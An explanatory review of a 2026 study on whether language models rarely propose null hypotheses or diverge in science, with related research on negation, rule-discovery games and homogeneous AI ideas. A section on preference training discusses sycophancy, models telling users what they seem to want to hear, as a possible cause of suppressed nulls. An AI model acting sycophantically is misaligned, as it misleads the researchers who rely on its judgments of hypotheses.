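# The claim that contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science

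## What the paper claims and how the claim changed

Scientific research usually starts from a hypothesis, a proposed answer to an open question that data could contradict. Scientists now get some of their hypotheses from language models, AI systems that are trained to predict text and can answer questions and propose ideas. In June 2026, six researchers posted *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, a study of how those ideas differ from the ones scientists come up with on their own. They have since changed the title and narrowed several of the claims.

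*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the current version of the paper, describes how the team invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before journal publication) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to take part. For each preprint, the team extracted the factual background and the open question, which it calls the context and the puzzle, and gave these to 26 language models in place of the paper. The models proposed hypotheses without seeing the scientists' own. Each scientist then received five of the models' hypotheses to rate. In all, 6,749 scientists took part, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Team members Honglin Bao, Siyang Wu, Xiao Liu, Sida Li and James Evans work at the University of Chicago, and Shiyun Cao works at Harvard. Bao and Evans designed the study.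 Evans declares an affiliation with Google, whose Gemini and Gemma models are among those tested.

Scientists already use language models in this way. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. People who were exploring research directions often asked the model to propose what to investigate. People who were developing a specific question typically brought the idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. The academics had all signed up for the product, so the sample is weak evidence of how common the habit is among scientists at large. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed over 600 scientists and found that nearly half use some form of AI every day. Respondents also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. OpenAI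 staff and a contractor wrote the first paper and a largely Google team wrote the second, but neither company gains much from reporting a backlog. If ideas arrive faster than laboratories can test them, it matters a good deal which ideas the models propose and which they would reject.

### Diverging and negating

Suppose earlier research has found that an evening cup of coffee delays sleep in people who rarely drink coffee, and a team wonders what it does to people who drink four cups a day. Most people given that background would propose something like "the delay is shorter, because the body has grown used to caffeine". Diverging means proposing something unlike what the others propose, for instance that regular drinkers fall asleep on time but wake early, when the caffeine wears off and withdrawal begins. Negating means proposing that the expected effect is absent, for instance that an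 evening cup makes no difference to how soon regular drinkers fall asleep.

Divergence and negation can each happen without the other. If all 26 models answered "no difference", they would be negating without diverging. A model could also propose twenty different effects of coffee without ever suggesting that it has none. Judging divergence requires comparing a hypothesis with others, whereas a reader can spot a negation in a single sentence.

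Bao and colleagues count only substantive null hypotheses, in which the researcher predicts no effect. They exclude the statistical null hypothesis, a formal assumption of no effect that researchers nearly always hope to reject when they run a conventional significance test. For example, a team that expects coffee to delay sleep will still test its data against the assumption that coffee has no effect.

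### Why science needs rival ideas and absences

The geologist T. C. Chamberlin argued in 1890 that researchers should keep several working hypotheses alive at once to avoid growing attached to one. The biophysicist John Platt turned this into a procedure in *Strong Inference* (1964): list the rival explanations, design an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, run it, and repeat with whatever is left. The procedure can only exclude explanations that are on the list. If everyone on the coffee team proposes tolerance to caffeine, they will measure how long people take to fall asleep but not when those people wake up.

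The philosopher Karl Popper's argument in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* bears more on negation. He held that a theory is informative about the world only to the extent that it rules out possible observations. "Coffee delays sleep, except in people who drink it daily" rules out more than "Coffee may affect sleep in some people", which is compatible with almost any data. The exception also gives critics a second prediction to test. This is roughly what Bao and colleagues mean when they write that a predicted absence marks the limits of a theory.

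One of the works they cite reports a famous null result in physics. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light. If the Earth were moving through the ether, light would take slightly different times to travel along the direction of motion and across it, and turning the apparatus would shift a pattern of bright and dark bands by about 0.4 of the distance between bands. Michelson and Morley reported that the shift was certainly less than a twentieth of that. This result became one of the main pieces of evidence against the ether.

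The episode does not fit the study's definition well, however. Michelson and Morley were looking for an effect, so they found its absence rather than predicting it, and their paper would probably not count as containing a substantive null hypothesis. Scientists can arrive at a negative result by proposing an effect and failing to find it. A model that proposes only positive effects does not prevent this, provided that people run the tests and publish the failures, but it would not propose studies designed from the start around an expected absence.

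Bao and colleagues describe a null hypothesis as informative only when prior literature leads people to expect an effect, so more null hypotheses are not always better. For example, the hypothesis that a mug's color has no effect on sleep is almost certainly true but uninteresting, because nobody expected an effect. They treat the rate at which human authors propose nulls as a point of comparison and describe humans, too, as imperfect at negative reasoning.

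It is also harder to show that an effect is absent than to show that it exists. A team that fails to detect a delay in sleep may have recruited too few people. One remedy is an equivalence test, in which the researchers first decide on the smallest effect that would matter, say five minutes, and then check whether the data rule out an effect that large in either direction. Bao and colleagues use a pair of such tests for their own claims that two things do not differ, and several of those claims are important to the paper.

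### What the models do and how one compares their ideas

During training, a language model receives passages of text and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word or fragment more probable, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. To answer a question, the model produces one word or fragment at a time according to these probabilities. Developers usually train the model further, partly on human preferences, to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions.

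A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In those steps, it can propose a hypothesis, find a fault in it and try another. Bao and colleagues tested seven reasoning models and nineteen non-reasoning ones. They list model families from OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI, but none from Anthropic.

To tell whether hypotheses resemble one another, the team needed a measure that works on tens of thousands of them. They used embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and developers build embedding models so that texts with similar meaning get similar lists. SPECTER2, an embedding model for scientific writing that the team used alongside a more general one, turns a text into 768 numbers. One can picture each list as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Cosine similarity then measures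 how closely two arrows, *a* and *b*, point in the same direction:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so the arrows point in nearly the same direction. The lists (3, 4) and (−4, 3) give 0, a right angle. Identical directions give 1. A group of models is converging when their hypotheses for the same paper have high cosine similarity.

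Embeddings are better for measuring divergence than negation. Embedding models often place contradictory sentences close together when they share a subject and almost all their words, as "coffee delays sleep" and "coffee does not delay sleep" do. Bao and colleagues therefore counted null hypotheses with a classifier that detects wording such as "no effect".

### From June to December

Bao and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on 6 June 2026, the third on 10 August, and the fifth on 3 December.

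In the August version they wrote that no model "spontaneously proposes null hypotheses". In the December version they wrote that every model does so far less often than human authors, who do it in only 0.8% of papers. One unprompted null hypothesis from any model would refute the August claim. The December claim would still hold if the models proposed many, as long as each model's rate stayed well below the human authors' rate on the same papers. Anyone with the hypotheses can check the December claim by counting.

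The newer wording, "rarely says no", also fits the experiment better because it describes a habit, whereas a lack of imagination would be an inability. The team gave the models a context and a puzzle and asked for hypotheses, without specifying that any should predict an absence, so the results concern what models offer by default. A scientist who wants a null hypothesis about coffee can ask for one. Bao and colleagues call the step from "A is associated with B" to "A is not associated with B" a cognitive primitive, meaning one of the basic moves of scientific thought.

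Bao and colleagues gave more ground on divergence. According to the December version, non-reasoning models did converge on similar hypotheses, but reasoning models were indistinguishable from human authors in diversity, so half of the June title no longer holds for those seven models. A figure caption in an earlier version had already described reasoning models as covering a more diverse region than non-reasoning ones, but added that the authors could draw "no robust conclusions" about how reasoning models compared with humans. The December version instead claims that there is no difference, which is the kind of claim the equivalence tests are meant to check. The authors report that all their claims of this kind hold up under those tests.

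They also made weaker claims for their simulation of what happens to a field's knowledge as it relies more on AI. In an earlier version they drew "three findings" from it, including a collapse of knowledge at high levels of AI use that steepens as null results disappear. In December they instead presented three patterns that the model illustrates, and called the simulation conceptual, with parameters "motivated by, but not calibrated to" their data. That seems to me the right way to describe any model of this sort, since the harms are among its assumptions.

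 The output can show what would follow from those assumptions, but it adds no evidence that any of it is happening.

Smaller edits change the claim in the same direction. The paper had used "adoption" of a hypothesis and now uses willingness to pursue it, which better describes an answer that a scientist picks on a survey scale. Resemblance to a scientist's own ideas had been the strongest "driver" of adoption and is now the strongest "correlate" of willingness.

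The new title covers more than the old one in one respect, because Bao and colleagues now use "rarely says no" in two senses. They mean that a model rarely proposes that an expected effect is absent when it generates hypotheses, and that it rarely gives a bad hypothesis a low score when it judges them. These behaviors need not have a common cause, since a model could be a lenient judge and still propose many null hypotheses.

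"Thousands of scientists find" fits the results on judging, which use the scientists' ratings as the standard. It fits the count of null hypotheses less well, because nobody asked the scientists whether the models proposed too few. That count comes from running the classifier on the models' hypotheses and on the authors' own. Another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, had extracted the authors' hypotheses from the papers. The scientists were asked only to confirm the extraction, and 98.6% of them did.

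## Why models might propose so few absences

Human authors rarely propose null hypotheses, and every model does so even less often. These two facts may have different causes, since something that discourages people and models equally could explain why null hypotheses are rare but not why models propose fewer of them. Bao and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the gap but directly tested only one, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

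### What the published record leaves out

Studies that find no effect tend to stay unpublished, a pattern the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called the file drawer problem in 1979. Language models learn largely from published text, which may contain too few reports of absences for the models to learn to propose them.

In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) measured how often political science abstracts report null results. They had a language model classify the abstracts of 101,475 articles from 156 journals. Of the 39,820 articles that used statistics, 94% reported at least one significant result in the abstract, 18% reported at least one null result, and 2% reported only null results.

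To work out how many null results there should be, they assumed that a typical test has a 25% chance of detecting a real effect, that 75% of the hypotheses political scientists test are true, and that 5% of tests of false hypotheses come out significant by chance. The share of tests that find nothing is then

$$1 - (0.75 \times 0.25) - (0.25 \times 0.05) = 0.80$$

If a study runs five independent tests, each with an 80% chance of finding no effect, all five will find none about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). For the published abstracts to look as they do, a study with five null results can have only about a 4% chance of being published with a null result in its abstract. The exact figure depends on the assumptions, but the filter against null results stayed strong when Briggs and colleagues varied them.

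They also cite a comparison from psychology, in which 96% of results in standard articles were significant, compared with 44% in registered reports, which journals accept before anyone has collected the data. Some of the filtering happens before researchers submit anything to a journal. The publisher Springer Nature, in *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal*, surveyed researchers who had null results, thought them worth sharing and had not yet tried to publish them. Of these, 69% worried that journals would be unlikely to accept them.

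All of this concerns null findings, whereas Bao and colleagues counted null predictions. Adding every unpublished null result to the training data would mostly add cases where researchers predicted an effect and didn't find it. Models might learn from these cases which effects to doubt, but few of the cases would show a researcher predicting an absence.

The file-drawer effect also does not easily explain the gap, because the human authors publish in the same literature. In a check on journal articles from 2026 that had no preprint, Bao and colleagues found that authors predicted a null in about 1.0% of cases and no model did so in more than 0.35%. A model that reproduced how often published papers contain null hypotheses would land near 1%, so something else must be lowering the models' rate.

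Experiments with simulated participants suggest that models predict too many effects. Researchers ask a model to answer as a series of different people would, then analyze the answers as if they came from a real experiment. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) reports that simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 published main effects but only 6 of 22 interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. A high score on published effects is weak evidence of accuracy, since a model that produced effects everywhere would do well on any set of mostly positive findings. Studies that originally found no effect are more informative. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), large replication efforts by Cui and colleagues found that models often produce larger effects than people do, and significant results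 where the original studies had none. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) also describes a tendency to overestimate effects.

A one-sided literature would lead models to propose few absences. Simulated participants who vary less than real ones would have the same effect, because small differences between groups then become statistically significant more easily.

### Rare patterns and likely answers

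A language model has a fixed number of internal values to store what it learns from a far larger body of text. Training reduces the model's average error, which favors common patterns over rare ones. Bao and colleagues suggest that negation may be among the things lost in this compression.

If compression makes models drop nulls (hypotheses of no effect) because they are rare, larger models should propose more of them, since they have more room for rare patterns. The study's figures show no such trend. In a sample of 10,000 papers, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 proposed a null for 33 and the 70-billion-parameter version for 15. Among the Gemma 3 models, the counts were 7, 32 and 16 from smallest to largest. It is also unclear why compression would remove this kind of sentence. "Has no effect on" is a common phrase, and a model only has to join it to two variables already in the context.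 Compression seems more likely to remove the obscure facts a model would need to judge which effects are doubtful.

A model could also learn the right frequency and still fail to show it. Software that samples text from a model usually has a setting called temperature, and values below 1 make likely continuations even likelier. Suppose a model gives "no effect" a probability of 1% and "some effect" 99%, and makes the choice in a single step. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares both probabilities and rescales them:

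$$\frac{0.01^2}{0.01^2 + 0.99^2} \approx 0.0001$$

A one-in-a-hundred answer has become a one-in-ten-thousand answer. Real hypotheses take many steps to write, so the numbers would differ, but rare answers would still become rarer. Running the same models at several temperatures would show how much this matters.

Models also have trouble with negation when it is already in the prompt. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built a benchmark of about 105,000 pairs of prompts, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", and tested eight models. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

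The open models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident of it. Yoon and colleagues traced this to how the models process "not". The word weakens the components that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens others that favor a stock alternative, such as "Paris". When the association with Madrid is strong enough, the model still answers "Madrid" despite the weakening.

Where people expect an effect, a model probably associates the two variables strongly too. If the same mechanism operates when models write hypotheses, they would fail to negate where a negation would be most valuable. It is very uncertain whether it does, because the tasks differ. The models in this experiment had to obey a "not" in an odd question, which a reader might even take for a mistake, whereas Bao and colleagues' models had to come up with the "not" themselves.

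### Training to please

A base model is a model before the further training that turns it into an assistant. That training relies partly on human preferences, and people tend to prefer agreeable answers, so it can make the model sycophantic, meaning that it tends to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

Someone who asks how coffee affects the sleep of heavy coffee drinkers seems to expect an effect. Many of the puzzles in the study are worded this way. One asks how the choice of a lead compound affects the formation of a solar-cell film. "It makes no difference" is a legitimate answer, but it can look like a refusal to help.

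If this training were the main cause, base models should propose many more nulls than their tuned versions. Bao and colleagues compared three pairs of base and tuned models on the puzzles from the 2026 journal articles and concluded that there is no consistent pattern. The tuned version of Qwen3-4B proposed 71.1% fewer nulls than its base model, and the tuned Ministral-3B proposed 91.0% fewer, but the tuned OLMo-3-7B proposed 3% more.

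That is fair, but two very large drops and one negligible rise are hardly evidence against the idea. Three pairs can't settle it either way. Each developer has its own training recipe, so the results may show that only some recipes suppress nulls. All three models are small by current standards. Base models also follow instructions less reliably, so they may produce longer or looser lists, which have more chances to contain a null. Because tuning combines several kinds of training, even a consistent drop would not show that sycophancy was responsible.

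The percentages also don't show how many nulls each model proposed. If the base version of OLMo proposed 33 nulls across 10,000 puzzles, 3% more would be a single extra one. The missing counts matter more for Ministral, whose tuned version proposed about a tenth as many nulls as its base version. If the tuned version proposed nulls for more than roughly 0.09% of puzzles, the base version proposed them as often as the human authors did, or more often. In that case, tuning would have introduced the shortfall, at least for that model.

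DeepSeek trained another pair of models in the study, its V3 assistant and its R1 reasoning model, from the same base model. V3 proposed a null for 20 of 10,000 papers and R1 for 5. The two differ in how DeepSeek trained them after that, so this later training probably affects how often a model proposes an absence, whether or not a tendency to please is the reason.

Tuning can improve some aspects of how models handle negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Truong and colleagues in which larger models were often less sensitive to negation, and only instruction tuning eased the problem. Tuning could easily help a model understand "not" while making it less likely to produce a negation unprompted.

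The study's prompt may also have contributed, because it asked for hypotheses that were "relevant, publishable, novel, and feasible". If a model has learned that null results are hard to publish, avoiding them would be a sensible way to follow that instruction. Human authors work under the same pressure, but nobody reminds them of it each time they think of a hypothesis. It would be easy to test this explanation by removing the word "publishable" and counting the proposed absences again.

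### Do models look for a no?

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Many people guessed something narrower, such as even numbers going up by two, and kept proposing triples like 8, 10, 12, which fit both rules and so couldn't expose the mistake. Only 6 of the 29 announced the correct rule on their first try. The others had proposed about one triple that contradicted their guess for every four that agreed with it.

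A preference for testing examples that fit one's guess is not always a fault. If the guess is broader than the true rule, testing such examples is the way to find out. This approach fails when the guess is too narrow, which is the situation Wason set up.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on a version of this game, counting the same model with and without reasoning as two. All eleven ran more agreeing tests than contradicting ones. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers with words. A model might see a bat, a bird and a tarsier and have to discover that the rule is "animals" rather than "vertebrates". Across 100 games, non-reasoning models chose agreeing tests 66% to 82% of the time. The stronger reasoning models did so 24% to 39% of the time and usually won more games.

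Jhaveri and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning can make the habit worse. They tested three Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. With it on, the models found more rules but ran a smaller share of contradicting tests. In the largest model, contradicting tests fell from 50 to 14 per hundred agreeing ones. This comparison is cleaner than the one between groups in *FALSIFYBENCH* because it holds the model fixed. The difference between those groups may come from other aspects of how developers trained the models.

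These games are only indirect evidence about null hypotheses, because a player who believes in a positive rule can still test an example that should break it. The models also behave much like Wason's participants. Among participants whose first announced rule was wrong, about 80% of tests agreed with their guess. A habit that people and models share could help explain why null hypotheses are rare, but not why models propose fewer of them than people do.

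People have a related tendency to overlook removal. In *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, Adams, Converse and colleagues (2021) found that people trying to improve something tend to add to it and often miss that they could take something away. In one task, participants had to stabilize a Lego structure. They were able to remove a brick, but more of them did so when the instructions mentioned that removing bricks was free. Removing a brick differs from predicting that it makes no difference, but both require people to consider an option that nothing in front of them suggests.

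Bao and colleagues describe people's bias as one of attention and AI's as one of evidence. I doubt the division is so clean, because reminders help models too. Jhaveri and colleagues borrowed two prompts from research on people. In the first, they told the model to pick a property of its last triple and try the opposite. In the second, they told it to look for two complementary rules at once. Among the reasoning models, average success rose from 42% to 55% with the first prompt and to 57% with the second. Among the non-reasoning models, it rose from 19% to 25% with the first but fell to 13% with the second.

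Bao and colleagues' methods also show that a model can write a null hypothesis on request. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to produce 2,000 labeled examples for their classifier, prompting it for either a null or an alternative hypothesis. When it wasn't asked for a null, o3-mini proposed one for a single paper in 10,000. The nulls it wrote on request were textbook ones, though, which it could write without any reason to expect an absence. To propose a good null, a model has to know which expected effect is likely to fail.

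### Failed experiments that nobody wrote up

Scientists often know what doesn't work from sources that models often lack. Bao and colleagues point to failed experiments, rejected grants, abandoned notebooks and conversations within laboratories. A researcher who has spent years giving coffee to people who drink a lot of it, without seeing any delay in their sleep, has good grounds for predicting an absence that a model trained only on published papers would lack.

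On this account, giving models more published text should not help much, and adding the papers' introductions and related work produced no systematic change in how often they proposed nulls. This is weak support, because the same result would follow if tuning or sampling were to blame. In 90.6% of the cases where authors had proposed a null, no model did so, which is stronger evidence. Either the text often lacked whatever led the authors to expect an absence, or the models failed to use it.

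Sometimes the models missed an absence that they clearly could have proposed without inside knowledge from a laboratory. One puzzle asked how the political mix of people's social media feeds over a period such as six months relates to their feelings about the opposing party. The human hypothesis was that changing the mix would make no difference, because hostility between parties rests on stable identities. GPT-4o and o3 both proposed that it would make a difference.

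Some of the human advantage may also come from hindsight. The team took the authors' hypotheses from finished papers, and researchers sometimes present a result as if they had predicted it. Two graduate students who examined 100 null statements from published abstracts agreed that all of them were null, but often disagreed about whether each had begun as a prediction or a finding. If some of the authors' null hypotheses began as findings, the study compares models that had to guess with people who already knew the answer. Registered reports would allow a fairer comparison, because their authors commit to hypotheses before they have the data.

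## Whether models' hypotheses are all alike

A model that avoids null hypotheses can still propose something nobody expected, so Bao and colleagues measured the variety of the models' hypotheses separately from how often the models proposed null hypotheses.

### Measuring spread

The simpler of the two measures compares hypotheses that different models wrote for the same paper. Average cosine similarity was highest among the nineteen non-reasoning models. Models from the same developer were no more alike than models from different developers, possibly because developers now use largely similar training data and methods.

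Some of this similarity comes from the subject, since any two hypotheses about coffee and sleep share most of their vocabulary, whatever they claim. To remove the shared part, the team turned each puzzle (with its context) and each hypothesis into an embedding of 768 numbers, reduced every embedding to two or three numbers, and subtracted the puzzle's numbers from the hypothesis's. The difference represents the step from the question to the proposed answer. Each model counts as one source, and all the human authors together as another. A source's spread is the standard deviation of its steps along each dimension, averaged over the dimensions.

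Suppose two models each answer four puzzles, and that the embeddings have already shrunk to two numbers. All the values here are invented.

| Puzzle | Model A's hypothesis | A's step | Model B's hypothesis | B's step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | (5, 4) | (1, 1) | (7, 6) | (3, 3) |
| (9, 1) | (10, 3) | (1, 2) | (12, 0) | (3, −1) |
| (2, 8) | (4, 9) | (2, 1) | (1, 11) | (−1, 3) |
| (6, 6) | (8, 8) | (2, 2) | (5, 5) | (−1, −1) |

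Model A's steps have a standard deviation of 0.5 in each dimension, and Model B's have 2, four times A's spread. A's steps are always short and in roughly the same direction. A model that answered every puzzle with some version of "the effect depends on the dose" might produce steps like these. Without the subtraction, the positions would mostly reflect which papers the puzzles came from.

This measure compares a source's answers to different questions with one another, so it can't show whether two sources agree. If seven models all gave Model B's answers, each would have a spread of 2, and only the same-paper comparison would show that their answers were identical.

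### Reasoning models spread more widely

The team used three methods to reduce the embeddings to fewer dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the embeddings vary most, gave a spread of 0.15 for reasoning models and 0.09 for non-reasoning models, in both two and three dimensions. A second method, t-SNE, gave 38.1 against 17.8 in two dimensions and 16.1 against 7.5 in three. The units are meaningful only within each map, so only the ratios can be compared, and these were about 1.7 with PCA and 2.1 with t-SNE. On the 2026 journal articles, a third method, UMAP, gave a ratio of about 1.3. The size of the gap depends heavily on the method, but reasoning models always had the larger spread, including when the team switched to the scientific embedding model SPECTER2.

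Reasoning models and human authors did not differ significantly in diversity, so the December version describes them as indistinguishable. The evidence is weaker than that word suggests, because the comparison included only seven reasoning models and could easily have missed a sizable gap. The equivalence tests in Bao and colleagues' supplement cover prior experience with AI, differences between fields, and seniority, but not the spread of reasoning models compared with that of authors.

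The evidence therefore no longer supports the June claim that AI can't diverge when it comes to reasoning models, though there is little evidence that they match people. The claim still stands for non-reasoning models, which are a shrinking share of the models scientists use. Reasoning itself may not explain the difference, because the two groups also differ in age and training. Running one model with its reasoning switched on and off would be a cleaner test.

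These numbers also depend on embeddings, which can reflect wording as well as ideas. An embedding model may place two versions of the same hypothesis some distance apart, such as "regular drinkers fall asleep on time but wake early" and "habitual caffeine intake preserves sleep onset at the cost of terminal insomnia." It may also place "coffee delays sleep by blocking adenosine" close to "coffee delays sleep by raising body temperature" because the wording is nearly the same, though the proposed mechanisms differ. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that embedding similarity doesn't separate the objects of research from relations and mechanisms. If reasoning models write longer and more specific hypotheses, some of their extra spread could come from style.

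Reducing 768 numbers to two or three also discards most of the information. Bao and colleagues say they did it because variance across all 768 dimensions would otherwise obscure meaningful differences. That is reasonable, but it means the result holds for a few chosen directions. The t-SNE figures deserve the least weight because t-SNE, unlike PCA, distorts the distances between texts to preserve which ones are neighbors, and a standard deviation measures distance.

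Finally, hypotheses can be varied without being original. A program that picked sentences at random from medical textbooks would produce more varied output than any scientist.

### One question, many answers

In the study, each model proposed only as many hypotheses for each paper as that paper contained, so it had little chance to repeat itself on any one puzzle. Other researchers have asked models the same question repeatedly.

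In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots and examined more than 70 models. In one experiment, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. Most of the 1,250 answers fell into two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. On a subset of the requests, answers from two different models were on average 71% to 82% similar. Bao and colleagues use the name "artificial hivemind" to describe how their non-reasoning models clustered.

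But many people would also think of a river first. Jiang and colleagues had people rate the models' answers but did not collect people's own answers on the same scale, so their results show that models resemble each other but not that people are more varied.

Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, compared the range of ideas in responses from people and AI. They collected college admissions essays (1,600 by people and 1,000 by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini), lists of unusual uses for a brick or a knife (481 from each source), and solutions to a problem between people (1,018 from each). They scored how far each response expanded the range of ideas beyond the usual clusters. For a brick, these include building things and weighing things down. A response scores high if it lies far from every cluster, like grinding the brick up to make a dye,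 or falls between clusters, like stacking bricks to play a giant version of Jenga.

To compare the sources fairly, Moon and colleagues repeatedly drew 120 responses from each and scored them in a common pool. People scored higher on all three tasks, by 0.99 standard units for the essays, 1.30 for the unusual uses and 1.14 for the problem. The essay result is the least surprising, since applicants write about their own lives and a model has no life to draw on, but people have no such advantage when listing unusual uses for a brick.

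Because 120 people could be expected to vary more than one model asked 120 times, Moon and colleagues repeated the brick task with 66 different models in place of GPT-5-mini, each supplying one list of ten uses. The human advantage was 1.51 units, so adding more models produced far less variety than adding more people. When people worked with GPT-4 on uses for a fork, their answers were also less varied than those of people working alone, though by a smaller margin of 0.39.

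Moon and colleagues' results are enough to reject the idea that models leave out only bad human ideas. They measured each human response's distance from a panel of AI responses and related it to nine measures of quality or achievement. Greater distance went with better outcomes on five measures and made little difference on the other four. The strongest association was with the rated creativity of essays, at 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The association with the overall quality of solutions to the problem was 0.02. The unusual human answers were therefore more original and about as good as the others.

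When people listed unusual uses, the lists that expanded the range of ideas more also received higher originality scores, with an association of 0.45. For GPT-5-mini's lists, the association was −0.11. Pushing a model away from its usual answers may therefore produce strange ideas more readily than good ones.

Although GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model, these results don't necessarily contradict the finding that reasoning models are as diverse as human authors. Bao and colleagues measured spread across answers to different puzzles, such as one about perovskite films and another about gut bacteria, so a model can raise its score by following the details of each puzzle. The brick task repeats the same question. A model could respond flexibly to each new question and still give the same few answers whenever one is repeated. For a scientist with one puzzle, variety among answers to the same question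 matters more, particularly if hundreds of colleagues are putting similar puzzles to the same model.

### Starting from an unlikely combination

Bao and colleagues prompted the models to be creative and to reach beyond what they knew, but the non-reasoning models' hypotheses still clustered. Several groups have instead tried changing what the model starts from.

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, look for research directions that make sense but that no existing group of researchers is likely to propose. They used a language model to break 16,068 papers about language models into short statements of method, and a clustering program to group statements that recur across papers into 273 building blocks, which they call idea atoms. A typical paper contains about three.

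The team then trained two small models. The coherence model learns which atoms tend to appear together in a paper and gives a high score to combinations that resemble a plausible paper. The availability model learns which atoms tend to belong to the same researcher. It is trained to match part of the list of atoms a researcher has used to the hidden rest of that list. Given a new combination, it finds the researchers whose past work fits best and takes their median fit, so that one person who has published on everything can't make every combination look available.

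The method can now rank every possible combination of three atoms, about 3.35 million in all, by

$$F = (1-\beta)\,z_C + \beta\,z_U$$

where *z*<sub>C</sub> is the combination's coherence and *z*<sub>U</sub> is its unavailability, both in standard units. With β at 0, the ranking favors whatever looks most like a normal paper. With β at 1, it favors whatever researchers are least likely to think of, sensible or not. Artiles and colleagues set β to 0.7, kept the top 300 combinations and had Claude Opus 4.7 write each one up as a proposal.

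For comparison, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the full list of atoms and asked for novel but feasible combinations, either in 300 separate conversations or as one list of 300. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. The score would range from 1 if all 300 ideas were identical to 300 if no two shared an atom. The last column gives the average quality rating from ten paid raters with postgraduate degrees.

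| Source of the 300 ideas | Effective number of different ideas | Share with a near-duplicate | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 250.4 | 8.0% | 3.75 |
| Artiles and colleagues' method | 225.2 | 51.3% | 4.03 |
| Claude, one list | 197.9 | 81.7% | not rated |
| Gemini, one list | 182.7 | 94.0% | not rated |
| Gemini, separate conversations | 97.4 | 94.0% | 3.68 |
| Claude, separate conversations | 56.5 | 96.3% | 4.03 |

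Three hundred separate requests to Claude produced the equivalent of fewer than 57 different ideas. Giving it access to its running list raised that to 198, most of the way to the new method's total, at almost no cost. Much of the repetition, then, comes from the fact that a model in a fresh conversation has no access to its earlier answers. A single scientist can fix this by asking for a long list, but that doesn't stop many scientists working separately from getting the same ideas as one another.

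The quality ratings are weak evidence because they come from only 40 reviews. Random combinations also scored higher than Gemini's, which suggests that Claude can make almost any three atoms sound like a decent project. Larger comparisons favored the new method, but a language model judged them.

A forecasting test is more convincing because it didn't rely on anyone's judgment. Artiles and colleagues rebuilt the whole system from papers published before 2025, ranked 1.14 million combinations and checked how many of the top 10,000 appeared in papers from 2025. Ranking by coherence alone found 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared, 36 times as many as expected by chance, but all except 29 of the 762 had already occurred in earlier papers. Raising β to 0.4 reduced the total to 453 but increased the number of new combinations to 40, about three times as many as expected by chance.

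The method recovered fewer combinations at higher settings of β, with 31 at 0.6, 16 of them new, and none at 0.9. The 300 ideas in the table came from a setting of 0.7, so the test gives them less support than the headline figures suggest. An idea that doesn't appear within a year isn't necessarily bad, especially if it was chosen because few people would think of it. Two of the researchers founded Tiptree Systems, which sells tools of this kind.

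Artiles and colleagues also saw ideas drift back toward familiar topics as they were developed. They gave ten ideas from each source to an automated system that refined them, ran experiments and wrote reports. Two of Claude's ten ideas concerned interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, but eight of the ten resulting reports did. None of the reports based on the new method's ideas concerned interpretability. Measuring only the initial proposals may therefore understate how similar the finished research is.

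### Telling the model less

In *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) withhold part of the problem from the model, the opposite of giving it an unusual combination. The name comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who argued in 1960 that people create by generating ideas without knowing which will work and then keeping the ones that do.

In the first stage, a model reads a shortened description of the task, searches for a paper that might inspire it, and proposes an idea. Only then does it see the full description and write a program to carry the idea out. Xu and colleagues tested five models, all with reasoning switched on, on twelve tasks in biology, machine learning, neuroscience and spacecraft navigation. They scored each proposal by

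$$\text{creativity} = (1-p)\,u\,(1-v)$$

where *p* is how likely the model is to produce the same idea again, *u* is how well the program performed, and *v* is how strongly existing knowledge suggested that it would work. An idea that fails completely scores zero however unusual it is, which makes this a stricter standard than spread.

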